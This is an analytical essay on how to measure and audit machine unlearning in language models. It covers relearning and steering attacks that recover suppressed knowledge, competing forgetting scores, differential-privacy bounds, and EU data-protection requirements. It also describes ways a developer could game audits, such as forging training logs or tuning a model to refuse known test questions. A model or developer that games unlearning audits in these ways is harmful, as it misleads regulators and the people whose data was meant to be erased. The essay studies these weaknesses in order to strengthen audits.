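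Xu and colleagues found what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and rose only to 31.5 percent after retraining on unrelated text. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, so the method damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. For relearning, this experiment used only unrelated text or part of the retain set. Retraining on part of the forget set is a harder test, and in their main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore most of the accuracy.

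To remedy this, Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning them. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, retraining on name questions about other authors restored nothing. However, the rewording had also lowered the similarity between the retraining text and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22, about the same as for the same-topic text that had earlier failed to restore anything. Some of the resistance may therefore have arisen because the retraining text no longer matched what the model had unlearned.

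Some methods aim to make retraining harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. They tried many learning rates and training lengths, and the best combination brought accuracy back to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. Accuracy recovered less at other settings, so a tester who had tried only one of those would have concluded that the model had forgotten more.

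## Is forgetting one quantity or several?

"Degree of forgetting" can mean at least four things: the effort needed to restore the knowledge, the share of facts lost, the probability that the model produces a given fact, and how deep in the network the change reaches. A single number can measure forgetting completely only if all four reflect one underlying quantity.

### Four percentages for one model

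Suppose a developer has trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about Carmen Montenegro. The figures below are invented. The first row covers all twenty facts about Montenegro, and the others cover only one, that Montenegro writes historical fiction. In every row, 0 percent stands for the original model and 100 percent for the retain model.

| What "degree" means | Measurement | Forgotten |
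|---|---|---|
| Share of facts lost | The model gets 10 of 20 facts wrong, and the retain model gets all 20 wrong | 50% |
| Probability of producing one fact | 0.18, compared with 0.90 in the original model and 0.10 in the retain model | 90% |
| Depth of the change | The hidden states lower the answer's log-probability by a fifth as much as the retain model's do | 20% |
| Effort to restore the fact | 5 training steps, compared with 100 for the retain model | 5% |

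All four percentages could be accurate. Lee and colleagues' depth scores showed that training a model to refuse can make an answer unlikely while leaving most of the fact in the hidden states. A few steps of further training may then bring the answer back.

The probability also depends on sampling temperature, a setting outside the weights that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. If the right answer, "historical fiction", has a probability of 0.18 and the only alternative, "romance", has a probability of 0.82, halving the temperature lowers the probability of the right answer to about 0.05. This doesn't alter the weights, so the depth of the change and the effort of relearning stay the same.

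But the four kinds of forgetting could have different percentages even if a single quantity determined them all. For example, halving a cube's width reduces its surface area to a quarter and its volume to an eighth, although the width determines both. To show that more than one quantity is involved, we need two models where the first has forgotten more on one probe and the second has forgotten more on another.

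### When one score loses nothing

Suppose we scale several probes so that a higher value means more forgetting, up to the level of the retain model, beyond which it would mean over-unlearning. If model A scores at least as high as model B on every probe and higher on at least one, any sensible combined score should rank A above B. This only requires the combined score to rise whenever one probe rises and the others stay the same, because we can get from B's results to A's by raising one probe at a time.

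The trouble starts with a third model, C:

| Model | Wrong answers | Depth | Relearning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Model C gives the most wrong answers, but it has the shallowest change and relearns fastest. To compare it with the other two, we have to decide how much each probe counts. Here are the weighted averages for three choices, with the remaining weight split equally between depth and relearning effort:

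| Weight on wrong answers | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.42 | A, B, C |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.63 | A, C, B |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | C, A, B |

Model A ranks above B in every case, as it must. C can rank first, second or last, and we can't tell from the measurements which is right. Pairs like A and C are common in practice, including among the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues ranked.

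A single number can preserve all the information in the probe results only if one hidden variable determines every result and they all rise and fall with it, as a cube's surface area and volume do with its width. Even then, the number would only rank models by how much they had forgotten, not measure the size of the differences, because the square of the variable would determine the results just as well.

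Within one kind of probe, a single variable can be almost enough to describe forgetting. When researchers changed only the number of answers they sampled, the ranking of unlearning methods barely changed. Yoon and colleagues compared three ways of detecting leaked answers and found that they also agree almost perfectly, though this is less surprising because all three are applied to the same text.

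Different kinds of probe agree less well. In the tests of the depth score, UNDIAL beat AltPO on depth but did far worse on membership inference, so the two methods are a real example of models A and C. Cheng and Amiri followed a curve between two unlearned models, and along it the privacy score went from one extreme to the other while three other scores barely changed.

### Knowledge of cyberattacks, concept by concept

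Even within one subject, a model may lose some parts and keep others. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, tested this with knowledge of cyberattacks. They used a public catalogue of attack techniques to divide this knowledge into 13 domains, such as reconnaissance and privilege escalation. Their test set has about 26,000 easy questions, each on one technique, and 8,000 harder ones that combine about two techniques on average.

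They then used cognitive diagnosis, a method from education that estimates which concepts a student has mastered. It uses a table of which concepts each question tests and a record of which questions the student got right. A student who fails questions that test both fractions and percentages, but passes those on percentages alone, probably has trouble with fractions. Here the students were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and versions of them at several stages of unlearning. A small neural network was trained to predict which answers would be right by learning each model's mastery of each concept and the difficulty of each question.

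Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to both models. On Llama, NPO combined with training on the retain set lowered mastery fairly evenly across the domains. GradDiff lowered mastery of command and control, which is how attackers direct machines they have broken into, much more than mastery of the other domains. After GradDiff, the model's overall accuracy was 16.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it still had some mastery of "collection", the gathering of data from a target.

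These two methods also differed in how much they removed. NPO with the retain set lowered accuracy only from 62.0 to 50.1 percent, and a small loss has less room to be uneven. A fairer comparison is between two methods with similar accuracy. Both add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, one to gradient ascent and the other to NPO:

| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy (%) | Average mastery (%) | What the model lost |
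|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0 | 57.3 | – |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 56.3 | 53.9 | Mainly one domain, resource development |
| NPO with penalty | 57.4 | 48.8 | Some mastery in several domains |

The model trained with gradient ascent has forgotten slightly more than the NPO model if we measure forgetting by accuracy, but slightly less if we measure it by average mastery.

Such reversals are rare in this study. Across the 18 models, including the two originals, average mastery correlates with plain accuracy at 0.93. For each base model, the two scores rank 26 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order. Someone who only wants to know which method removed more overall could therefore skip the diagnosis and use accuracy.

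Even and uneven losses across concepts can give the same average, as with the depth score, so the correlation doesn't show that the concepts disappear together. The correlation also results partly from the method, because Lang and colleagues calculate mastery and accuracy from the same answers. The evidence that one number is not enough comes from the results for separate domains, such as the surviving knowledge of "collection".

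The score also depends on how results are averaged. A second neural method gave a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but a third gave only 0.66. In the third method, a language model acts as a teacher and rates each concept "good", "fair" or "bad", which Lang and colleagues convert to 1, 0.5 and −1. A model that is good at half the concepts and bad at the other half then averages 0, while a model that is fair at everything averages 0.5. If "bad" counted as 0, both would average 0.5. Using −1 therefore makes uneven forgetting look like more forgetting, and Lang and colleagues say other values would also be suitable.

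The profile of concepts can guide further unlearning. Lang and colleagues identified concepts the model had retained, generated more training text on them, and continued unlearning. The model's mastery of those concepts fell, and its general ability declined slightly.

### A shared variable can be the wrong one

Lang and colleagues take the correlation of 0.93 as evidence that their mastery score is valid. They should be concerned that, in the same results, accuracy on cyberattack questions correlates even more strongly, at 0.97, with accuracy on ordinary computer science, which the models were supposed to keep. For example, plain gradient ascent lowered Llama's accuracy from 62 to 14 percent on cyberattacks and from 57 to 16 percent on ordinary computer science.

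These models seem to vary mostly along one dimension, but it may represent general damage to their knowledge of computing. If we hold accuracy on ordinary computer science constant, the correlation between mastery and accuracy on cyberattacks drops from 0.93 to about 0.4, which is a rough figure because there are only 18 models.

Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Tests of the same thing should agree with each other and agree less with tests of something else. The mastery score meets the first requirement, but the cyberattack questions barely meet the second. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

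A similar problem arises when researchers look for the abilities behind ordinary benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines latent factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities by explaining many test scores with a few hidden variables. Applied to language models, this method produces one dominant factor that appears to mostly reflect model size. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so scores on different tests rise together with model size even if the tests measure different abilities.

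Kearns's solution is a model in which size influences a set of capabilities, and the capabilities produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the results from a public leaderboard better than the usual factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method from computer science.

Kearns's warning seems to apply to unlearning too, though Kearns did not study it. A researcher might run ten forgetting probes on a hundred unlearned models, find one dominant factor, and call it the amount forgotten. But if long training had ruined some of those models, they would do badly on all ten probes, and the factor would mainly separate the ruined models from the rest. To test whether forgetting is one quantity, the researcher would have to control for the loss of general ability, or compare only models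 that had lost about the same amount of it.

### One internal measure and four recovery tests

If a single variable determined how recoverable forgotten knowledge is, a good measure of that variable should predict how well every kind of attack recovers the knowledge. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for such a measure in the internal activations of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

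They compare a model's activations for a question about a subject with its activations for the same question after replacing the names. Across questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Their main measure is the amount of scatter, so a higher value should mean less knowledge is left.

They then compared three such measures with the success of four tests on 44 or 45 unlearned models. One test puts worked examples in the prompt. Another adds an optimised string of characters to it. Steering pushes the model's activations towards the missing subject, and the last test is membership inference. The figures are rank correlations:

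| Internal measure | Worked examples | Optimised string | Steering | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the differences | −0.51 | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Entropy of the differences | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.48 | +0.20 |
| Entropy of the original activations | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.27 | +0.29 |

The main measure, in the first row, predicts only recovery through worked examples. That correlation is negative, as expected, since more scatter goes with less recovery, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The measure's correlations with the other three tests are practically zero.

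Entropy also rises as the activations spread out in more directions. In the second row, higher entropy correlates with more successful steering, so a model that looks more forgetful by this measure is easier to steer back to the subject. Of the twelve correlations in the table, only −0.51, +0.48 and +0.45 remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples depend on one coherent direction inside the model, while the other attacks may work better when there are more directions to exploit. They say they haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, the same change could make knowledge harder to reach by one method and easier by another, and no single recoverability score could describe both effects.

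The results show that a developer can't use the main measure as a general forecast of recovery. When Peleg and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one model at a time, only the correlations with worked examples were both stable and significant for this family of measures. The results don't prove that recoverability has several dimensions, because a noisy test correlates weakly with everything.

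### Recoverable means remembered

One reply to these disagreements is that forgetting does not come in degrees, because information that can be recovered at all has not been forgotten. On this strict view, a model that outputs Montenegro's genre after a hundred attempts still retains it, just as a model that outputs it on the first attempt does. The two differ only in how hard the information is to extract.

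Taken literally, the strict view is too demanding, since even a retain model sometimes gets the right answer by chance. A workable version is the earlier definition of removal, which uses the retain model as the standard. *Erased, but Not Gone* proposes a standard of this kind for image classifiers. The test is whether the unlearned model's internal activations have changed as they would have under retraining, and whether any remaining difference is random or structured. Random differences also arise between two retrained models, but a structured difference may be a trace of the deleted data.

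This version of the strict view does depend on degrees. To decide whether recovery is "no easier" than from a retain model, a tester has to measure how easy it is in both models and allow some margin for chance. The strict view then amounts to a pass mark on a graded scale. Its supporters can still deny that distances below the pass mark mean anything, and say that a model scoring 0.8 has failed just as much as one scoring 0.3.

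In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the choice of standard explicit for models that haven't unlearned anything. They asked 13 language models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it usually gets it right in at least one of two prompts that reproduce the passage leading up to it, and *knows* the fact if it usually answers each of four questions correctly. Two of the four run in reverse. For example, one question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and another asks which band played its first gig at that venue.

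GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without extra reasoning they fail to recall 25 to 33 percent. If "forgotten" meant "not known" in this sense, these models would have forgotten at least a quarter of the facts without any unlearning. On the strict view, a fact is forgotten only if it is not encoded, which means the model cannot produce it in any context. But a tester can try only some contexts, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their two prompts may miss facts that a model does encode.

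Between these two standards lie facts that a model has stored but can't reliably retrieve. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but didn't know directly. So even a single fact can be in one of several states, which we can rank from most to least accessible:

1. The model recalls it directly.
2. The model recalls it only after reasoning.
3. The model encodes it but can't recall it.
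4. The model doesn't encode it.

Calderon and colleagues found a fifth state that doesn't fit on the ordinal scale the other four seem to form for forgetting one fact. Sometimes a model failed both tests of encoding but still reached the answer by reasoning, perhaps from other facts. Such a model ranks last on storage but does better on recall than a model in the third state.

### Can a single fact be partly forgotten?

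In the graded view, even a single item can be partly forgotten. Wang and colleagues argue that membership in the training data is yes-or-no only after exact unlearning, and that after approximate unlearning each example lies on a spectrum. They describe its true position on that spectrum as "unavailable although it exists objectively". They also argue that grading each example can reveal failures that an average over the whole dataset would hide.

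This position is hard to find, even with their own method. In one case, a model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.99. With one mathematical transformation of the confidence and 128 reference models, the example had a membership score of 0.31, so the completeness of unlearning was 0.69. With an adjusted transformation and one reference model, the membership score was 0.67 and the completeness was 0.33, although the model's response was the same. Wang and colleagues consider 0.67 the more reasonable membership score because a confidence of 0.99 is so close to the original model's, but that judgement doesn't come from the spectrum itself.

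A test can also be fairly good at detecting whether an example was in the training data but bad at measuring how far a model was trained on it. On the image collection CIFAR-10, an established membership test called RMIA detected deleted pictures with an AUC of 0.64, close to the 0.67 of Wang and colleagues' method. But when both methods ranked models by how far they had been trained on the pictures, the correlation with the true order was 0.48 for Wang and colleagues' method and −0.36 for RMIA, so RMIA tended to rank the models in reverse order.

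Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a degree of knowledge for one fact without reference to unlearning. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. There are two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. For Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, the result depends on how they rank the answers:

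| Ranking by | Pairs in the right order | Degree of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| A classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 8 of 8 | 1 |

So the model knows this one fact to four different degrees, one of which is perfect. Gekhman and colleagues accept this and define knowledge relative to a scoring method. The degree also depends on which wrong answers they include. Adding an absurd wrong answer that every method ranked last would bring the number of pairs to ten and raise the first result from 0.375 to 0.5.

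They found many gaps of this kind in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the classifier found 40 percent more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities. For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who tested these models only by sampling would conclude that those facts were absent. The classifier learned from other questions to recognise signs of a correct answer, so its success shows that the information can be read from the model but doesn't show that the model can use it to answer.

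In a related debate about people, a common view is that someone either knows a fact or doesn't, but can partly know how to do something. *Know-How and Gradability* (Pavese, 2017) argues that this talk of degrees is a superficial feature of language, compatible with know-how itself being all or nothing. The two kinds of unlearning request differ in a similar way. It seems natural to say that a model has partly lost the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but odd to say that it has partly lost the fact that Montenegro writes historical fiction. Yet a partly lost ability could consist of many separate pieces of knowledge, each either present or absent. The results of Lang and colleagues fit both descriptions.

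There is better evidence that a single fact can be more or less accessible than that it can be partly stored. If a model says "historical fiction" in three of ten answers, it produces the whole fact each of those three times. The probability of the answer, the share of wordings that elicit it and the number of relearning steps all describe how easily the fact can be retrieved, so they can take intermediate values even if the fact is fully intact. An intermediate depth score may mean that part of the fact is gone from the hidden states, but the calibration test for that score varied only how many authors a model had seen, so it can't confirm this.

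Partial forgetting is easier to score for a set of facts than for a single fact. A model that loses ten facts out of twenty has lost half of them, and this fraction is on a ratio scale. It is the most natural graded score for a set, but it requires a yes-or-no verdict on each fact. Testing with fifteen wordings instead of one, or reading hidden states instead of sampling answers, changes the count.

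The count also depends on what we treat as one fact. Suppose a model has lost 12 of the 13 domains in Lang and colleagues' test. It has forgotten 92 percent of the domains, but if the remaining domain contains 20 of 100 techniques, it has forgotten 80 percent of the techniques. Even Montenegro's genre can be divided, since a model that answers only "fiction" has lost the rest of the answer. Calderon and colleagues labelled answers like this "partially" correct and left them out of the scores because they considered any weight for them subjective.

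## What would an auditor need from a forgetting score?

An auditor uses a forgetting score to make a decision, which might concern one person's deletion request, texts that a company no longer has a licence to use, or a model that could help someone build a weapon. How much a given degree of forgetting helps depends on the decision.

### Three kinds of audit

Each deletion request comes from one person, and for that person it either succeeds or fails. If a model completely forgets 98 of the 100 people who asked, the average is 98 percent, but the other two requests have still failed.

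A publisher whose licence has expired may want the model to stop reciting its books and the company to stop benefiting from having trained on them. An auditor can check for recitation book by book, again as pass or fail. The company's benefit is a matter of degree, and a figure might help the two sides agree on a payment. The sums can be large. Wang and colleagues mention that France fined Google €250 million for using publishers' content in its AI service without permission. WaterDrum's watermark score, which estimates the share of an owner's texts that still influence a model, comes close to what such a negotiation needs if the owner marked the texts before training. An average over the publisher's whole catalogue would hide the loss to an author whose only novel the model can still recite.

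Whether to release a model is a yes-or-no decision, but for a hazardous capability it depends on how much help the model would give and how much work it would take to restore what it has lost. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them about one technique. A model that gets 90 percent of those 50 right and guesses on the rest will score about 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though someone who wants to use that technique has lost almost no help.

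### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists several limits on this right, including freedom of expression and scientific research. Article 17 has no scale for how complete an erasure must be.

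It is hard to establish whether a trained model contains personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The opinion counts a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both "insignificant". This must be true "for any data subject", taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

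The phrase "for any data subject" rules out an average over people. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as its answers, and regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Personal data can also be inaccurate. If TOFU's fictional authors were real, a model trained to give plausible false answers about them would do well on most forgetting probes but would still make false statements about real people.

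Questions of degree matter again when a regulator has found an infringement and must choose a remedy, which can range from a fine to an order to erase the model. The EDPB says regulators may consider the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data and what is technically and financially feasible. It mentions unlearning only as a possible safeguard. For example, people could report that a model had reproduced their data, and the company could then assess unlearning techniques.

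Two drafts that the EDPB adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026 seem to set no number for the threshold. *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of identifying someone need not be zero but must be insignificant in practice. *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the guidelines won't allow black-and-white assessments and that data can stop being anonymous as techniques improve. A model that passes today could therefore fail later even if its weights don't change.

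The draft also follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this to models, an unlearned model might be anonymous for someone who can only chat with it but not for someone who can retrain it.

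The other draft is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The legal blog post *Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026) notes that the EDPB admits in this draft that companies can't yet easily make a model unlearn what it has learned.

The lack of a number is a problem for enforcement. When the 2024 opinion came out, Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights group EDRi warned that national authorities had so much discretion that enforcement could become inconsistent, Euronews (2024) reported.

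### A number that limits every test

One existing number does limit every possible test at once, including tests that nobody has thought of yet. It comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. Training involves chance, so unlearning and retraining each produce a range of possible models. An unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

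Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. This is the definition that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, except that they allow any reference procedure that trains only on the retain set. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

Now take any test for traces of the forget set, and let S be all the models in which it finds some. The true positive rate is how often the test finds traces in unlearned models, and the false positive rate is how often it finds them in retrained ones. The definition then becomes

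true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With a false positive rate of 1 percent and δ = 0, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

At ε = 5, the inequality above gives a limit of 148 percent, which rules nothing out. The 99.3 percent limit comes from the swapped version and is also too high to be useful in practice.

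The limit also applies to relearning, because training a model further and then asking it a question is a longer test. Suppose relearning on related text makes 10 percent of retrained models name Carmen Montenegro's genre. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the same relearning can make at most 27 percent of unlearned models do so. The limit also covers rewording, translation, repeated sampling and reading hidden states, so nobody has to choose how to weight these tests.

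The δ term allows for rare failures. A method with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01 could leave the forget set fully intact in one run out of a hundred and still satisfy the definition.

But ε describes a method rather than a finished model, so it doesn't measure how much a particular model has forgotten. It is also only an upper bound, so two methods with ε = 3 may leave very different amounts of knowledge behind. And it covers only the influence of particular data. If the retain set still contains other virology texts, a retrained model will learn virology from them, and a method with a small ε must produce a model with about as much virology knowledge. The guarantee may not be enough even for a deletion request, because a model could match retraining perfectly and still reveal facts about a person that it learned from news articles in the retain set. Such a model might fail the EDPB's test for anonymity.

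So far, the guarantee has limited use for language models. Most of the proofs require the training loss to be convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), and the losses of neural networks are not. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite only a handful of methods with proofs for non-convex losses. Exact methods such as sharding give ε = 0, but Wang and colleagues note that developers of large pretrained models can often use them only for fine-tuning. The approximate methods tested on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP have no proven ε.

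### Measuring ε from below

An auditor can show by testing that ε is at least a certain size, but can't prove that it is small. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide the candidate data into batches and train a model on a random half of them. They then make the model unlearn those batches and try to tell from the resulting model which batches it was trained on. If they guess right more often than a given ε would allow, the true ε must be larger.

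With a randomly chosen forget set from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, ε was at least 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set and at least 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning. The highest value, 142.5, came from a method whose proof holds only for convex losses, and this network's loss is not convex. For model clipping, whose proof does cover neural networks, the result was about zero, even at settings where the proof guaranteed only that ε was below 100,000.

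Part of this separation, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues call sharp, comes from how they ran the test. They split the forget set into 4,500 single pictures for the unproven methods but into six large batches for model clipping, because a single picture leaves too faint a trace under that method. With six batches and 100 runs, their formula gives a lower bound of only about 3.2 even if every guess is right, so model clipping could not have received a value of 80. Its result near zero still means that they could hardly guess better than chance.

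The lower bound can also be far below the true value. On one simple problem with a convex loss, the proven ε was 10, but the better of two audits gave a lower bound of only 2.5.

The only text in these experiments was Shakespeare's, and the model trained on it was a small network that predicts one character at a time. The audits of this model covered only unlearning methods without a valid proof. Each audit took 50 rounds of training and unlearning for calibration and ten more for the test. Nobody could afford to pretrain a large language model 60 times.

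### Why the final weights are not enough

A proven ε is a guarantee about a procedure, so an auditor needs evidence that the company followed that procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the final weights can't provide this evidence.

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Each step averages the changes computed from a small batch of texts, and different batches can give the same average. Suppose two texts would change a single weight by 2 and 4, which average 3. Two other texts that would change it by 1 and 5 also average 3. If someone asks the company to delete the text that gave the 4, the company can claim it used the other pair. By doing this for every step that involved the text, the company can forge a training log that omits the text but ends in practically the same weights.

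The same weights can result from training with the text or without it, so Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A company has to show that its procedure removes the influence of the data and that the company carried it out correctly. They add that this also applies to methods with a proven ε.

How much this matters depends on the audit. The EDPB's test for anonymity and an audit of a hazardous capability are both about what someone could get out of the model now. The weights determine the answer in both cases, although no auditor can try every way of getting at the knowledge. But whether a company trained on a publisher's books is about the past, and the answer could differ between two companies whose models have identical weights.

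Later work disputes how easy forgery is. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) describes two earlier replies. Baluta and colleagues found that tiny rounding errors grow during training, which makes an exact forgery unrealistic. Suliman and colleagues found that forged steps usually cause larger errors than ordinary randomness does. The paper also proves that only a tiny fraction of all possible data points can imitate a given training step. The proof covers simple models and, under certain conditions, more general ones. A batch chosen at random would be extremely unlikely to imitate the step, so the paper suggests that statistical tests could expose a forger. However, a forger searches for such data deliberately, and a search may find it easily even if it is rare.

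A company can also cheat without forging any step in its log. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that retrains only on permitted data, but selects data that teaches the model much the same things as the deleted data. An auditor who repeats every step in the log finds no errors. The method also passes checks that rely on marked examples planted by the data's owners. To catch it, an auditor would have to check how the company selected its data.

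Cryptography may help with that. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data, and includes defences against selecting data in this way. But as Wang and colleagues point out, running an approximate method faithfully doesn't guarantee that it removed all of the data's influence. For example, a company could prove that it ran gradient ascent correctly, but that procedure mostly suppresses knowledge. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) therefore defines an unlearning algorithm as an update together with a certificate that the update works, and treats test results alone as insufficient.

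### What the auditor has access to

Most of the scores in the earlier sections need more than a chat window:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can measure |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Recovery with reworded, translated or repeated questions |
| Its word probabilities as well | Truth ratio, extraction strength, membership inference |
| Its weights as well | Recovery after relearning or quantization |
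| The original model and a retain model as well | Depth score, share of knowledge left, relearning savings |
| The training data and the means to retrain many times | A lower bound on ε |

Berta and Cerquitelli observe in *Eraserhead at SVELA* that auditors rarely have the training data, the unlearning procedure or a retrained model. This limits them to the first three rows, where they can find surviving knowledge but don't know what score a model that never had that knowledge would get. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise describes definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test of independence that doesn't need a retrained model.

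An easier but partial solution is to ask the same model equally difficult questions about people who were never in its training data. If it guesses 4 percent of the answers correctly, 4 percent is a rough floor for its score on the people it should have forgotten. This corrects for guessing, but not for what the model could have learned about a real person from other sources.

### A developer who tunes to the score

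Once a score decides whether a model passes, developers will tune their models to it, and some may cheat. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes a provider that controls the whole training process and can fine-tune the final model to pass the checks. A provider that knew the questions in advance could train the model to refuse just those questions.

An honest developer can also report an inflated score by trying many settings and choosing the best result. Suppose a developer tries 27 combinations of settings, which all produce models with a true depth score of 0.70. If the measurements vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 0.80 on average. That is above the 0.77 cut-off that Lee and colleagues suggest, although every model's true score is below it.

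The obvious defence is to test the chosen model again with questions the developer hasn't seen. For a hazardous capability, the auditor can hold back whole topics. For a deletion request, the developer has to know which facts to delete, so the auditor can keep only the wordings, languages and relearning texts secret. Separate tests also help if a trick that works on one tends not to work on another. In experiments by Dorna and colleagues, the method that did best on forgetting did worst on privacy.

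### Requests to forget single facts

Someone might ask a company to make its model forget their old conviction but not their profession. The auditor then has to judge each fact separately and can't reduce noise by averaging over many facts.

SVELA, a shared task at the EVALITA 2026 conference in Italy, tested whether teams could tell if a language model had retained, forgotten or never seen information about invented people. The teams received models that had undergone unlearning by an unknown method, along with questions about these people in several languages. In one version they judged a model's knowledge of a person as a whole, and in the other its knowledge of a single fact.

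Berta and Cerquitelli computed statistics from the scores the model gives to each possible next word fragment, and trained a simple classifier on them. The measure was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three categories and averages the results, so that 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.32 to 0.33 per person and 0.28 to 0.29 per fact. The organisers' baseline scored 0.28 to 0.29 per person and about 0.27 per fact. If the three categories were equally common, random guessing would score 0.33.

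A low score could mean that the unlearning worked, because after perfect unlearning nobody should be able to tell a forgotten fact from one the model never saw. But a good test would still recognise the retained facts. If the three categories were equal in size, it would score about 0.67 even if it had to guess between the other two. Results near 0.3 suggest that the classifier also had trouble recognising what the model still knew. These results come from one team, which tested models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using output scores, without relearning or a retain model.

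The number of questions also limits what an auditor can conclude. If a model reveals none of twenty facts about Montenegro, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the leak rate for questions of this kind is below 14 percent. For a single fact, the auditor can ask the same question repeatedly. If 300 answers contain no leak, the chance that any one answer to that wording reveals the fact is probably below 1 percent. Whether 1 percent is "insignificant" depends on how many people are likely to ask.

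### Three ways to report the result

Suppose a company has made a model forget 100 people. Its average depth score is 0.91, and an auditor gets these further results, all of them invented:

| Test | Unlearned model | Retain model |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one fact recovered in 1,000 prompts each | 7 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| The same, after relearning on facts about other people | 31 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
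| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on a general exam | 61% | 62% |

The auditor could report only the depth score and a cut-off of 0.77. This format would treat every company alike. If the regulator fixes the cut-off in advance, nobody can pick a favourable test after seeing the results, and national authorities would have less room to disagree. The score also takes little enough compute to screen many versions of a model and reject the clear failures. But this model would pass even though seven people's facts are still recoverable, and the cut-off comes from experiments with invented authors and a 1-billion-parameter model.

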